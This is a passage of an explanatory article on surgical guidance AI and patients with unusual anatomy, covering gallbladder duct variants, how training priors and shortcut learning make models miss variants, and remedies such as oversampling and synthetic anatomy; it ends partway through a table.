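# Surgical guidance AI and patients with unusual anatomy

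## How surgical guidance systems work and how bodies vary

A surgical guidance system shows a surgeon where anatomy or instruments are, or where to cut, before or during an operation. Surgeons use these systems because much of what they need to locate is hidden, for example inside a bone or under a layer of fat. The two main types are scan-based navigation and video guidance. Scan-based navigation shows an instrument's position on a scan of the patient, much as satellite navigation shows a car's position on a map. Video guidance draws labels, colours or lines over live video from a camera inside the body. Both types can contain trained models, software that has learned from labelled examples what a liver or a bile duct looks like. Most of these examples show ordinary anatomy, because most patients have it.

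### Scan-based navigation

Spine surgery is the standard example of surgical guidance. To join two vertebrae, a surgeon drives screws through the pedicles, narrow bridges of bone beside the spinal canal, without being able to see where the tips are going. *Image-Guided Navigation in Spine Surgery* (Wilson, Fontenot and colleagues, 2024) divides the navigation of each screw into four stages.

Surgical guidance begins with a CT scan, a stack of X-ray slices that software turns into a three-dimensional model. At this stage, a person or a program has to segment the scan, assigning each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) to a named structure. A simple density threshold can identify much of the bone, because bone is much brighter than its surroundings on CT. Soft organs take more work. In the liver operations that *Navigated hepatic tumor resection using intraoperative ultrasound imaging* (2026)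 describes, the team outlined the liver and the tumour beforehand on CT or on MRI, which images soft tissue with magnetic fields. A trained model can do this outlining instead.

The next step is registration, which aligns the scan with the patient's body on the operating table. In the older method, the surgeon picks points on the 3D model and touches the same points on the patient's exposed bone with a probe. Software then calculates the shift and rotation that align the two sets of points. With newer designs, the surgeon doesn't have to touch the points. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over* (2026) describes one that uses markers software can find in the CT scan by itself.

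From then on the system tracks the instruments. Usually an infrared camera follows reflective spheres on each tool and on a reference frame attached to the patient, so the picture stays aligned if the patient shifts. Other systems use an electromagnetic field. The liver team glued a small electromagnetic sensor to the organ near the tumour, because the liver moves whenever the patient breathes or the surgeon pushes on it.

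The surgeon sees a monitor showing slices of the scan, the 3D model and the instrument at its computed position, often with the planned path ahead of it. The surgeon can use this picture to choose the entry point, angle or depth for a drill, or where to start cutting around a tumour. The picture can also be wrong with no visible sign of error. Wilson and colleagues guard against this by placing small metal screws in the spine before the scan. Later they touch a screw with the tracked instrument and check that the display shows contact. They also cite a study in which accuracy fell as the surgeon worked further from the reference frame.

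None of these four stages requires a trained model. Many navigation systems use density thresholds and point matching, which follow fixed rules. Assumptions about anatomy learned from data enter only where the maker has replaced a rule or a person with a trained model. A navigation error in a patient with unusual anatomy is therefore not necessarily an AI error.

### Video guidance

In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and watches a monitor fed by a camera inside the abdomen. Video guidance software passes each frame from the camera through a trained neural network, which estimates what structure each pixel or region belongs to. The software then overlays the result on the frame. This method uses no scan or registration, and in most such systems the network receives only the flat video image.

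*An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Keio University in Tokyo built one such system. An expert surgeon extracted 5 to 25 clear images from each of 73 videos of gallbladder removal. Two surgeons drew outlines on the images, an expert checked them, and a segmentation network learned to reproduce them. The system's overlay colours the gallbladder surface blue and marks in green an "alert zone", the tissue around the main bile duct that calls for caution. The overlap between the network's alert zones and an expert's was about 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match.

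The overlay is meant to prompt the surgeon's first cut. Ten trainee surgeons watched short clips and judged whether a given incision point was safe. They were right 58% of the time without the overlay and 90% with it. The clips were recorded, and the developers had left out patients with moderate or severe gallbladder inflammation, so the result is limited evidence about hard operations. It does show that a coloured patch can change where a surgeon would cut. In an earlier Japanese experiment, *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* (2023), surgeons also changed their judgments after viewing an AI overlay, revising their own marking of the ducts in 43 of 160 images. Evaluators judged 70% of the changes to be safer.

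Surgeons have used some guidance systems in live operations. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a narrative review, describes ten gallbladder removals in which Nakanuma and colleagues gave the surgeons two monitors. One showed the normal view, and the other marked the ducts and two landmarks with small coloured tiles. The marked view lagged by 0.09 seconds. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* (2026) describes a stomach surgery system with overlays that the surgeon can switch on and off. Its developers report that in one patient with dense adhesions, the overlay showed the edge of the colon, which was indistinct on the ordinary monitor, and so guided the surgeon in dividing the tissue beside it.

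Other systems mark zones as safe or dangerous, or judge whether the surgeon has exposed enough anatomy to proceed. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 reports on such models for gallbladder surgery. Twenty-four had not gone beyond offline or internal testing, six had reached the operating room, and one had followed a system after deployment. None showed a reduction in injuries. The review also distinguishes recognising the tissue in view from knowing the course of a duct that is still hidden, a difference that is easy to overlook when looking at a neat overlay.

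### Combined systems and robots

One system can combine both families. In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised TESSA, Smith+Nephew's system for operations inside joints. According to Becker's Spine's *FDA clears Smith+Nephew’s AI-powered arthroscopy platform*, it uses AI to build a 3D model from the patient's MRI or CT scan and overlays it on the live video. Its first permitted use is to help place the tunnel in the thigh bone for a new knee ligament.

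A surgical robot is distinct from a guidance system. The robot holds or moves the instruments, and it may use either kind of guidance, or none. The orthopaedic robots Mako and ROSA plan from CT or MRI scans, according to *Artificial intelligence and robotic technologies redefining precision and personalization in orthopedic surgery* (2026), while some other models rely on generalised landmarks instead of a scan of the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Surgical Oncology* (2026) describes chest surgery robots that the surgeon steers throughout, with added software that can recognise anatomy in the video.

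A robot does change how a wrong picture of the anatomy can affect surgery. Wilson and colleagues call a system passive if it only displays a path and active if it restricts movements that stray from the plan. With a passive system, the surgeon can look at the patient and disregard the screen. An active system restricts the surgeon's movements even if the plan is based on a mistaken outline.

### Gallbladder removal

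Most research on video guidance and unusual anatomy concerns cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder. The liver makes bile, a digestive fluid that drains into the small intestine through one main channel. The gallbladder stores bile and connects to that channel through a side branch, the cystic duct. Anatomists call the main channel the common hepatic duct above the junction and the common bile duct below it.

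To take out the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder with blood. The main bile duct has to stay whole. In the classic serious error, the surgeon mistakes it for the cystic duct and cuts it. Cosma and colleagues cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries from keyhole surgery in which a visual illusion was the primary cause in 97% of cases and poor technical skill in very few. If surgeons usually cause these injuries by misidentifying the duct, it makes sense that so many groups have tried to build software that recognises ducts.

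Surgeons already have a defence that needs no software. The critical view of safety, which the surgeon Steven Strasberg introduced in 1995, is a check before anything is cut. As Triantafyllou, Gondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Intraoperative Variations of Cystic Artery and Duct in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, set it out, the surgeon must:

- clear the hepatocystic triangle, the space between the liver, the cystic duct and the main bile duct
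- free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver
- see two and only two structures entering the gallbladder

Peregrin (2025), in *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury*, adds the professional advice to pause at this point and look again before clipping. The check suits unusual anatomy because the surgeon establishes which structures enter the gallbladder rather than assuming that the duct runs where textbooks put it. A patient with two cystic arteries will show three structures, and the surgeon then has to find out what the third one is.

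The critical view is well regarded, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation implies. Brunt, Deziel and colleagues (2020), in the *Safe Cholecystectomy Multi-Society Practice Guideline*, found no study that compared it directly with other methods and recommended it on expert opinion. de’Angelis, Catena and colleagues (2021), in *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury*, recommend it strongly, on evidence they grade as low quality. Indirect evidence does support it, as operative reports documented the critical view in only 33 of 528 bile duct injuries treated at an Amsterdam hospital. How often surgeons achieve it is also unclear. Brunt and colleagues cite published series in which surgeons achieved it in 90–95% of attempts, whereas Cosma and colleagues report a set of 431 videos in which the complete view was present in 4.33%.

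### How often the anatomy differs

An anatomical variant is a structure whose presence, number, course or shape differs from standard anatomy. Many variants cause no illness, and a patient may never learn they have one.

Triantafyllou and colleagues pooled 27 studies, with 9,618 patients in all, that recorded what surgeons found during keyhole gallbladder removal. The cystic artery was typical in 86.15% of patients (22 studies, 8,848 patients) and the cystic duct in 89.02% (5 studies, 2,068 patients). The particular variants were each much less common:

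| Variant | Pooled frequency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Artery runs behind the cystic duct | 14.95% | 5.57–31.07% |
| Artery runs in front of the cystic duct | 10.75% | 2.29–27.38% |
| Two cystic arteries | 7.18% | 4.98–9.74% |
| Right hepatic artery loops into the triangle | 6.26% | 1.66–13.36% |
| Cystic duct shorter than 20 mm | 5.39% | 0.46–14.67% |
| Cystic duct longer than 40 mm | 1.91% | 1.11–2.91% |
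| Stray right hepatic duct enters the triangle | 1.03% | 0.08–2.72% |
| Two cystic ducts | none found | – |

The stray right hepatic duct drains part of the liver, so cutting it is a bile duct injury. About one patient in a hundred has this duct. The double cystic duct is even rarer, and Triantafyllou and colleagues cite a count of 16 cases worldwide.

In this small area of the body alone, between about 14% and 25% of patients have an unusual duct, an unusual artery or both. The 14% figure assumes that every patient with an unusual duct also has an unusual artery, and the 25% figure assumes that no patient has both. Peregrin cites a higher estimate from some experts, that only about half of all patients have typical ducts outside the liver, but gives no count to support it.

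The pooled numbers are rough. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and the studies almost certainly defined "typical" differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues define the typical artery as one that runs above the duct, yet the pooled share of arteries in that position is only 55.24%. Surgeons may also miss subtle variants during an operation or fail to record them, which would make the true frequencies higher.

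### How often the bile duct is injured

Brunt and colleagues put the rate of major bile duct injury at 0.15–0.36% in recent large studies, and the rate of all biliary complications, including bile leaks, at 1.5%. The upper figure for major injury comes from a Swedish register that captures more than 90% of the country's gallbladder removals. The lower figures come from US administrative records, which may miss cases. A Czech national register recorded 186 major injuries in 76,345 planned operations (0.24%), according to *Major iatrogenic bile duct injury during elective cholecystectomy*. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2025) gives injury rates of 0.3% for emergency keyhole operations and 0.1% for planned ones.

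Robotic surgery has not lowered the rate of bile duct injury. In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2025), a study of US Medicare patients, injuries occurred in 0.72% of robot-assisted operations and 0.23% of ordinary keyhole ones. One surgeon Peregrin interviewed suspects that colleagues use the robot for the hardest gallbladders. That may explain part of the difference, but the threefold gap also appeared among low-risk patients.

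US surgeons remove between 750,000 and a million gallbladders a year, and Brunt and colleagues estimate that even a 0.3% injury rate means 2,300 to 3,000 major bile duct injuries. An injured patient may face repeated procedures, long-term narrowing of the duct and a higher risk of death.

Unusual anatomy around the gallbladder is dozens of times more common than major injury during surgery, so most patients who have it must come through unharmed. Surgeons notice the extra vessel, dissect a little further, or stop to X-ray the ducts. A guidance system adds a learned prior to this process, meaning the assumptions about anatomy that a model has from its training data before it processes the current patient. A wrong assumption harms a patient only if it produces a wrong picture, the picture reaches the surgeon without a warning, and the surgeon acts on it before another check intervenes.

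## How training teaches a model to expect typical anatomy

A model learns how common each anatomical arrangement is from how often it appears in the training examples. If nearly all the patients in those examples have one cystic duct on the usual course, the model tends to predict that arrangement when an image is ambiguous. This usually makes its output more accurate, but it makes errors more likely in patients with a variant.

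### The learned prior in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong this push can be. In terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a patient has the variant, based on how common it is, before anyone looks at the image. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image is if the patient has the variant than if they do not. The posterior odds are the product of the two.

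Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a variant, and a patient with the variant is 4 times as likely to produce a given image as a patient with typical anatomy. The prior odds of the variant are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 4 to 99, a probability of 4/103, or about 4%. Typical anatomy is still about 96% probable, even though the image is evidence for the variant. The same evidence would give a probability of 24% for a variant as common as a double cystic artery, which Triantafyllou and colleagues put at 7.18% of patients. The 1% variant would be more likely than typical anatomy only if the image were more than 99 times as likely with the variant as without it.

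This arithmetic is correct, since about 96 in 100 patients with equally ambiguous images would have typical anatomy. The danger is in how the software handles the other 4%. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) sets out the textbook rule, which accounts for how harmful each mistake is. If missing a variant is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag the variant once its posterior odds pass 1 to 100. The odds here, 4 to 99, are well past that.

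Software that displays the highest-scoring label treats both mistakes as equally bad. Choosing labels this way seems to be the usual practice. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) checked 53 papers that used public medical image datasets. Roughly three-quarters did not say how they turned scores into decisions, and the team assumes that these papers took the highest score.

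### How far a neural network follows Bayes' rule

Training adjusts a neural network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is "proper", meaning that on average it is lowest when the output equals the true probability. A network that minimised it perfectly, with unlimited data and flexibility, would therefore output the Bayes posterior for the population it trained on. This is why a trained network resembles Bayes' rule, although it does not multiply odds and has no stored prior that an engineer could look up and change.

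Real networks fall short of this. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that training searches a limited family of functions and finds only an approximate minimum. The resulting model may not even be calibrated. When a model is calibrated, about 40% of the cases it scores at 40% turn out to be positive. They prove that a model is close to calibrated when no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce the loss much, and they think large modern networks roughly meet this condition. Older image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets closely, were poorly calibrated. Surgical datasets are mostly small, so models trained on them may be poorly calibrated too.

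Good calibration alone would not protect patients with variants. If 1% of patients had a variant, a model that gave every patient a 1% chance of having it would be perfectly calibrated but would never identify which patients had it.

Many guidance networks have no output for "variant". They mark regions of the picture, and their learned prior covers where a structure usually lies and what shape it usually has. An early version of the gallbladder landmark system from Oita University in Japan may show the effect of such a prior. Tokuyasu, Iwashita and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an artificial intelligence system using deep learning*, judged its output acceptable in 22 of 23 test videos. They suspected that it failed in the other video because the landmarks lay low in the picture, and they had not shifted any training images vertically to prepare the network for that.

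### Why average loss hides rare failures

Training minimises the average loss over all examples, and developers usually report an average score too. Suppose 1% of patients have a variant, and a model is right on 99% of typical patients but on none with a variant. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0, or about 98%. Getting every variant right would add one percentage point. Correcting the remaining errors in typical patients would add 0.99 points, and training has 99 times as many typical examples to learn from.

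Real software can score well overall while missing unusual anatomy. In *VERIDAH*, Möller, Schoen and colleagues (2026) compared programs that name the vertebrae in spine scans. Most people have twelve thoracic (chest-level) and five lumbar (lower back) vertebrae, but some have one more or one fewer of either. An existing program, SpineNetV2, named every vertebra correctly in 91.49% of MRI test subjects but recognised none of the unusual thoracic counts. About 8% of the test subjects had such a count, so a program that missed them all could still score about 92%. The researchers had deliberately added extra anomalies to the test set, so the overall score could have been even higher on a more ordinary sample.

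Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a dataset contains unidentified subsets on which a model may do much worse than its average. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, typically ones that were rare, badly labelled or hard to tell apart from the rest.

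Developers can score patients with variants separately only if someone has recorded which patients have them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures often don't match the information developers have recorded, such as age or scanner type. Software can look for failures without such records by grouping similar images and comparing the model's performance across the groups. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports that this method exposed systematic gaps in medical image classifiers. It can only work if the test set contains enough patients with the variant to form a group.

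### Where variants drop out of the data

Developers can exclude unusual anatomy before training starts, when they choose their cases. The Oita team had 230 videos of gallbladder removal and kept 95, all with mild or no inflammation, for the version it later tested on surgeons. *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* states that the team excluded operations with severe inflammation or abnormal biliary anatomy because the landmarks were difficult to annotate. It does not report how many of the 135 excluded videos showed abnormal biliary anatomy.

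The exclusion is understandable because a wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. But the team drew both the 76 training cases and the 19 test cases from the same 95, so the exclusion also removed abnormal ducts from the test. The system's scores (an overlap of 0.526 for the main bile duct and 0.208 for the cystic duct) therefore come from patients whom surgeons had found comparatively easy to label. The 2020 paper has the same gap. Tokuyasu and colleagues wrote that their model seemed able to handle well-known variations in biliary anatomy, but also that they had not considered such variations when choosing videos.

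Even without any exclusions, a set this small could easily have missed a rare variant by chance. If 1% of patients have the variant, the probability that 95 randomly chosen patients include none with it is 0.99 to the power 95, or 38.5%. The probability is 47% for the 76 training cases alone and 83% for the 19 test cases. For the 73 videos that Sonoda and colleagues used to build the Keio University system, it is 48%. Counting images instead of patients makes these datasets look bigger than they are. The Oita team took 1,754 images from its 95 videos, but those images show the anatomy of only 95 patients.

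If a variant does get into the data, the annotators may label it as typical. In the Oita images, fat and membrane covered the ducts, so the annotating surgeon couldn't see them directly and relied on experience to judge where to draw them. In a patient with an unrecognised variant, the drawn line would follow the usual course, and the model would be trained to reproduce it. Tokuyasu and colleagues also found that their two expert annotators agreed poorly until they reviewed the videos together.

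Möller and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels alone by retraining their vertebra-naming program, VERIDAH, after relabelling its training scans as though everyone had twelve thoracic vertebrae. The scans themselves still showed the anomalies. On CT, the program's recognition of unusual thoracic counts fell from 96.3% to 25.9%. These percentages fit 26 and 7 out of 27 patients, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The share of subjects with every vertebra correctly named fell only from 99.2% to 93.7%.

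Variants can also disappear because the list of labels does not include them. TotalSegmentator, a public tool and dataset for labelling CT scans, has no label for a sixth lumbar vertebra. Schwing, Schehr and colleagues (2026) explain in *CTSpinoPelvic1K* that when a patient has six, a model trained on such a list will either shift the names of the whole column by one level or merge one vertebra into its neighbour. In Bayesian terms, a missing label has a prior of zero, so the model cannot assign it however clear the image is.

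Schwing and colleagues responded by publishing 802 CT records of the spine and pelvis, with labels for a sixth lumbar vertebra, a thirteenth thoracic vertebra and ribs on lumbar vertebrae. These labels still depend partly on convention. The paper shows two patients with nearly identical pairs of short ribs above four lumbar vertebrae, which the annotations call lumbar ribs in one patient and stunted twelfth ribs in the other. The difference came from the convention that a spine has five lumbar vertebrae, rather than from the ribs themselves.

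Removing an explicit assumption from the code may not be enough to make a model recognize unusual anatomy. An older vertebra-naming method by Meng and colleagues has a hand-written prior that penalizes any sequence with an unusual vertebra count. When Möller and colleagues set the penalty to zero, recognition of unusual thoracic counts rose only from 11% to 15%, so most of the failure had some other source.

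### Shortcut learning

A model can also reach the right answer by relying on a feature that has little to do with anatomy but happens to accompany the correct label in the training data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In a well-known case, models that screened chest X-rays for pneumonia could identify which hospital an image came from, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

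*Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in a model that marks safe and dangerous zones for cutting. The data were 2,627 labelled images from 289 videos of gallbladder removal, recorded at 136 institutions in 37 countries. Surgeons mostly work in the safe zone, so their instruments tend to be there, and they usually point the light there too. A model could therefore learn to mark any bright patch that contains an instrument as safe.

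To test for reliance on instruments, the team picked 23 short clips in which the tools moved but the background barely changed. From each clip, it took 50 pairs of nearly matching frames in which the tools were in widely separated positions from one frame to the other. A model that relied on anatomy alone would mark both frames the same way. The overlap between the two predictions averaged 0.87 and was 0.67 in the worst clip. In the paper's examples, the predicted safe zone grew where the instrument was.

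To test the effect of lighting, the team digitally brightened random spots in each test image and compared the model's predictions before and after. The results were worst when the extra light fell on the predicted safe zone, where surgeons normally point their light. On average, 5% of the pixels the model had marked as dangerous changed to safe, and another 5% changed to background.

The remedy was to break the link during training. The team cut 215 pictures of instruments out of the training videos and pasted them into training images at random positions and angles. Two pasted instruments per image worked best:

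| Training method | Mean overlap | Worst clip |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.873 | 0.668 |
| One pasted instrument | 0.893 | 0.698 |
| Two pasted instruments | 0.908 | 0.765 |
| Three pasted instruments | 0.897 | 0.780 |
| Two black instrument shapes | 0.879 | 0.652 |

The black shapes, used as a control, covered as much of the image as real instruments but hardly improved the overlap, so hiding parts of the picture doesn't explain the gain. With random brightening during training, the share of dangerous pixels that could turn safe fell from 5% to 1.5%. The remedy was incomplete because, with two pasted instruments, consistency improved in only 19 of the 23 clips.

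The corrected model scored about the same as the original on the ordinary test set. Protserov and colleagues expected this because the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images, so using it raises a model's score. Adding images from more hospitals would not expose the problem if surgeons everywhere hold their instruments where they intend to cut.

The study did not test unusual anatomy or videos of less experienced surgeons operating. Still, it suggests how a variant could become more dangerous. A surgeon who has misread an unusual duct will have the instrument and the light in the wrong place, and a model that relies on those cues would tend to mark that place as safe. The display would then match the surgeon's mistaken reading when an independent check would be most useful.

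### More data

Collecting more patients at random adds cases of a variant to a dataset but doesn't increase the variant's share. The model gets more examples of what the variant looks like, but the prior probability it assigns to the variant stays the same. For very rare variants, even the number of cases hardly increases. None of the 802 records that Schwing and colleagues published has a thirteenth thoracic vertebra.

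Training mostly on typical hearts can do little to prepare a model for unusual ones. Researchers pretrained the CineMA model on more than 50,000 heart MRI images from a mostly healthy population. On common heart diseases, its outlines of the right ventricle, one of the heart's two main pumping chambers, had an overlap of 0.911 with the reference. In *SV-Cine*, Cunge, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of CineMA on 20 patients born with only one working ventricle, and the median overlap for the right ventricle was 0.00.

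Adding more varied cases to the training data is more promising than adding more typical ones, though it may not fully solve the problem. In *An interpretable model of spectral scattering of arterial pulse waves*, Huang (2026) simulated blood flow through the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries that supplies the brain, and trained a classifier to locate blockages from the flow in the neck. The classifier distinguished twelve classes of lesion with 95.1% accuracy, but it was less reliable when the arteries had a variant arrangement. Augmenting the training data restored only part of the lost robustness, even though a simulation can produce as many cases as the researcher wants.

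### Oversampling

If real variants are scarce, developers can repeat the ones they have during training. VERIDAH's training used each spine with an anomaly four times per round and each ordinary spine once. Möller and colleagues did not test this step separately, so it is unknown how much it contributed to the program's success.

Oversampling raises the prior that a model learns for a rare variant. If each example of a 1% variant appears four times, the variant's share of the training examples rises to 3.9%. The ambiguous image from the earlier example is four times as likely with the variant as with typical anatomy, so by Bayes' rule the model's probability for the variant rises from 4% to 14%. If developers give the two groups equal shares, it rises to 80%. The probability in real patients is still 4%, so a system that raised an alarm on every such image would be wrong about 96 times in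 100.

This distortion can be corrected. Godau and colleagues tested classifiers on 30 medical image tasks, including some from keyhole surgery, and varied how common each class was. The further the real frequencies moved from those in development, the less trustworthy the scores became. Adjusting the outputs with an estimate of the real frequencies reduced the average penalty for errors by 25%. Alsulaimawi's related method learns the likelihood ratio from balanced data, then multiplies it by the prior for the patients at hand. Developers can also deliberately keep the inflated prior if they judge that missing a variant is much worse than a false alarm.

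Neither method can add information that the images lack. If the dataset contains one patient with a double cystic duct, repeating that patient a hundred times may teach the network to recognise that patient. *CarveMix-RC* (2026), a study of brain scans taken after tumour surgery, argues that giving rare structures more weight cannot make up for a lack of anatomical diversity. The usual ways of varying images, such as rotating, stretching and brightening them, mostly change how the anatomy looks, not how it is arranged. Tokuyasu and colleagues expanded their data 26-fold this way, but urged caution because the method creates images of patients who don't exist.

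### Synthetic anatomy

A more ambitious remedy is to generate new anatomy. Iacono, Meola and colleagues (2025), in *Generative data augmentation for biliary tract detection on intraoperative images*, used an image generator to produce part of the training set for a bile duct detector in gallbladder surgery. Synthetic images help with variants only if they show variants, and a generator tends to produce the anatomy that is common in its own training images. Venkatesh and Speidel (2025), in *Towards Application Aligned Synthetic Surgical Image Synthesis*, warn that generators often reproduce their training images, and that training on the output can make a model worse. They steered a generator towards images that proved useful for training, and segmentation improved by 2–10% on three surgical datasets. Under-represented classes improved considerably, but a rare class is something like an instrument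 or organ that seldom appears, not a rare form of a common organ.

Two studies of developing brains trained models on synthetic images. *Pathological MRI Segmentation by Synthetic Pathological Data Generation in Fetuses and Neonates* (2025) describes turning healthy scans into artificial abnormal ones. Networks trained on the artificial scans outlined brain structures better than networks trained on the healthy originals, although outlines of the cerebellum did not improve. Synthetic cases made from 33 healthy scans in one collection also worked better overall than cases made from 256 scans in another. In *AWR-Net* (2026), synthetic ultrasound helped more with severely abnormal fetal brains than with others. However, the training schedule that gave the best overlap with the reference outlines gave less accurate boundaries in the severe cases, which would matter if a surgeon relied on those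 boundaries to guide a cut.

The clearest measurement of the gain on unusual anatomy comes from Cunge and colleagues. They had only 11 real single-ventricle hearts to develop their model with. From these and other hearts with birth defects, they generated 500 synthetic cases covering many types of defect. They also gave the network three yes-or-no facts from each patient's diagnosis: whether the left ventricle was underdeveloped, whether the right one was, and whether the heart had only one ventricle. They then removed one ingredient at a time and tested each version on the same 20 patients:

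| Version | Median overlap, right ventricle |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.72 |
| Without synthetic hearts | 0.36 |
| Without pretraining on ordinary hearts | 0.24 |
| Without the diagnosis | 0.14 |

The synthetic hearts doubled the overlap, but the diagnosis improved it even more. In Bayesian terms, those three facts replace the prior for the whole population with a prior for this patient. The new model started from CineMA, so the pretraining result also qualifies CineMA's poor performance. What a network learns from ordinary hearts is useful for unusual ones, as long as it has information that the heart is unusual.

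In 19 children at a second hospital, the overlap for the right ventricle held up at 0.73, but the overlap for the left fell to 0.76, from 0.89 in the first group. The model missed one child's left ventricle entirely.

This success would be hard to repeat with the gallbladder. Doctors normally diagnose a single ventricle long before anyone plans an operation, but a surgeon may discover a stray bile duct only during the dissection. The generator also produces only the kinds of defect in its training data. For a variant as rare as the double cystic duct, someone would probably have to design the synthetic examples by hand.

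## What video guidance does when ducts and vessels are unusual

A patient's right posterior duct, which drains the back of the right side of the liver, may run down through the hepatocystic triangle and join the common hepatic duct close to the cystic duct. *Pre-operative assessment of living liver donors’ liver anatomy and volumes* lists a right posterior duct that drains into the common hepatic duct among the variants surgeons need to know. After the surgeon has cleared away some of the fat, the monitor may show the gallbladder, the cystic duct and, next to the cystic duct, a centimetre of a second pale tube, while fat still hides the rest of it.

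Suppose the video model has six labels: gallbladder, liver, cystic duct, main bile duct, cystic artery and background. It has no label for a stray duct. The model scores every label for each pixel, and the display shows the highest-scoring one. For pixels on the second tube, the scores might be 0.40 for cystic duct, 0.35 for background and 0.25 for main bile duct (the numbers are invented). The display would then colour the tube as cystic duct, the duct the surgeon intends to clip and cut.

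A little glare could change the scores to 0.35 for cystic duct, 0.40 for background and 0.25 for main bile duct. Background now scores highest, so the display shows nothing there, even though the two duct labels together still score 0.60. A tube that looks somewhat like two familiar ducts can therefore be easier to miss than one that looks a lot like either. If "main bile duct" had scored highest, the name would still be wrong, but the surgeon would probably keep away from the tube.

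A model that marks zones can make a different mistake, because it doesn't name structures. It learns from areas that experts have marked as safe or dangerous. Tissue close to the gallbladder is usually safe to dissect, so the model may mark the stray duct as safe along with the tissue around it.

Lung software has a similar naming problem. *Reflecting Topology Consistency and Abnormality via Learnable Attentions for Airway Labeling* (2024) explains that many airway branches don't fit the established names, and that if a doctor relies on the labels to steer a camera through the airways, labelling errors can make the procedure fail. For gallbladder surgery, nobody knows how often each error occurs in patients with a stray duct. Cosma and colleagues found few studies that reported results separately for anatomical variation.

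### Hidden ducts

All of this assumes that part of the stray duct is visible. If fat covers the whole duct, the camera records only light from the fat's surface, and the picture may be the same whether or not a duct runs underneath. If so, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a variant with a 1% prior probability still has a 1% probability after the model has processed the frame. A larger network or more training can't change this, because the frame doesn't contain the information. A bulge or a change of colour would move the ratio away from 1, but such clues are often weak.

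The display can show a duct even when the duct is hidden in the video frame. The Oita University model, for example, learned to draw fat-covered ducts along their usual course. An inferred duct can look the same as a visible one, so Cosma and colleagues recommend that displays distinguish the two. They also recommend avoiding any "green light" that a surgeon could take as permission to cut.

To learn about a hidden duct, the surgeon needs another source of information, such as further dissection or a cholangiogram, an X-ray taken after injecting dye into the ducts. *Using neural networks to autonomously assess adequacy in intraoperative cholangiograms* describes software that labelled the anatomy on these X-rays correctly in over 80% of cases. The developers suggest using it as a checklist that includes whether all three hepatic ducts are present. For the patient above, this check is more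 useful than identifying which pixels look like a cystic duct, because if the right posterior duct is missing from the X-ray, the surgeon has a reason to look for it elsewhere.

### Go and No-Go zones

The best-known zone model is GoNoGoNet, which marks "Go" zones where dissection is relatively safe and "No-Go" zones where it is hazardous. *Computer-aided anatomy recognition in intrathoracic and -abdominal surgery* (den Boer, de Jongh and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,364 training frames and 263 test frames for this project. The total of 2,627 matches the number of images in the shortcut study by Protserov and colleagues, so the two models probably learned from the same pictures.

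The usual score for such zones is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the pixels marked Go by the model that experts also marked Go. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of the experts' Go pixels that the model found. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

In internal testing, GoNoGoNet scored 0.70 for Go zones and 0.83 for No-Go zones, where 1 is a perfect score. Cosma and colleagues report that it scored 0.58 and 0.80 in external testing. Sensitivity for the Go zone was 0.52, so the model found only about half of the tissue that experts considered safe. Overall accuracy was still 0.92, probably because most of each picture belongs to neither zone.

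Missing safe tissue is less dangerous than marking tissue as safe where experts did not, so precision matters more than sensitivity for a patient with a stray duct. A Go/No-Go model that Protserov's group published in 2024 had a similar F1 for Go zones, 57%, but made the opposite, more dangerous kind of error. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* gives its sensitivity as 82% and its precision as 48%. More than half of what it marked as safe therefore lay outside the experts' safe zone, though some of that was probably harmless background.

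Cosma and colleagues also ran GoNoGoNet on recordings of 11 operations in which the bile duct was injured and 11 in which it was not. The surgeons in the injury group used their instruments outside the Go zone more often, which suggests that the zones reflect the risk of injury. But some of the movements that caused injuries were in Go zones, so the model would have marked those sites as safe. Others were in No-Go zones or unmarked tissue. Cosma and colleagues don't report whether any of these patients had unusual ducts. The surgeons never saw the zones, so the recordings can't show whether a warning would have changed the outcome.

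### New hospitals and small structures

Other gallbladder systems also did worse away from the data they were developed on:

| System and measure | Development data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| GoNoGoNet, F1 for Go zones | 0.70 | 0.58 |
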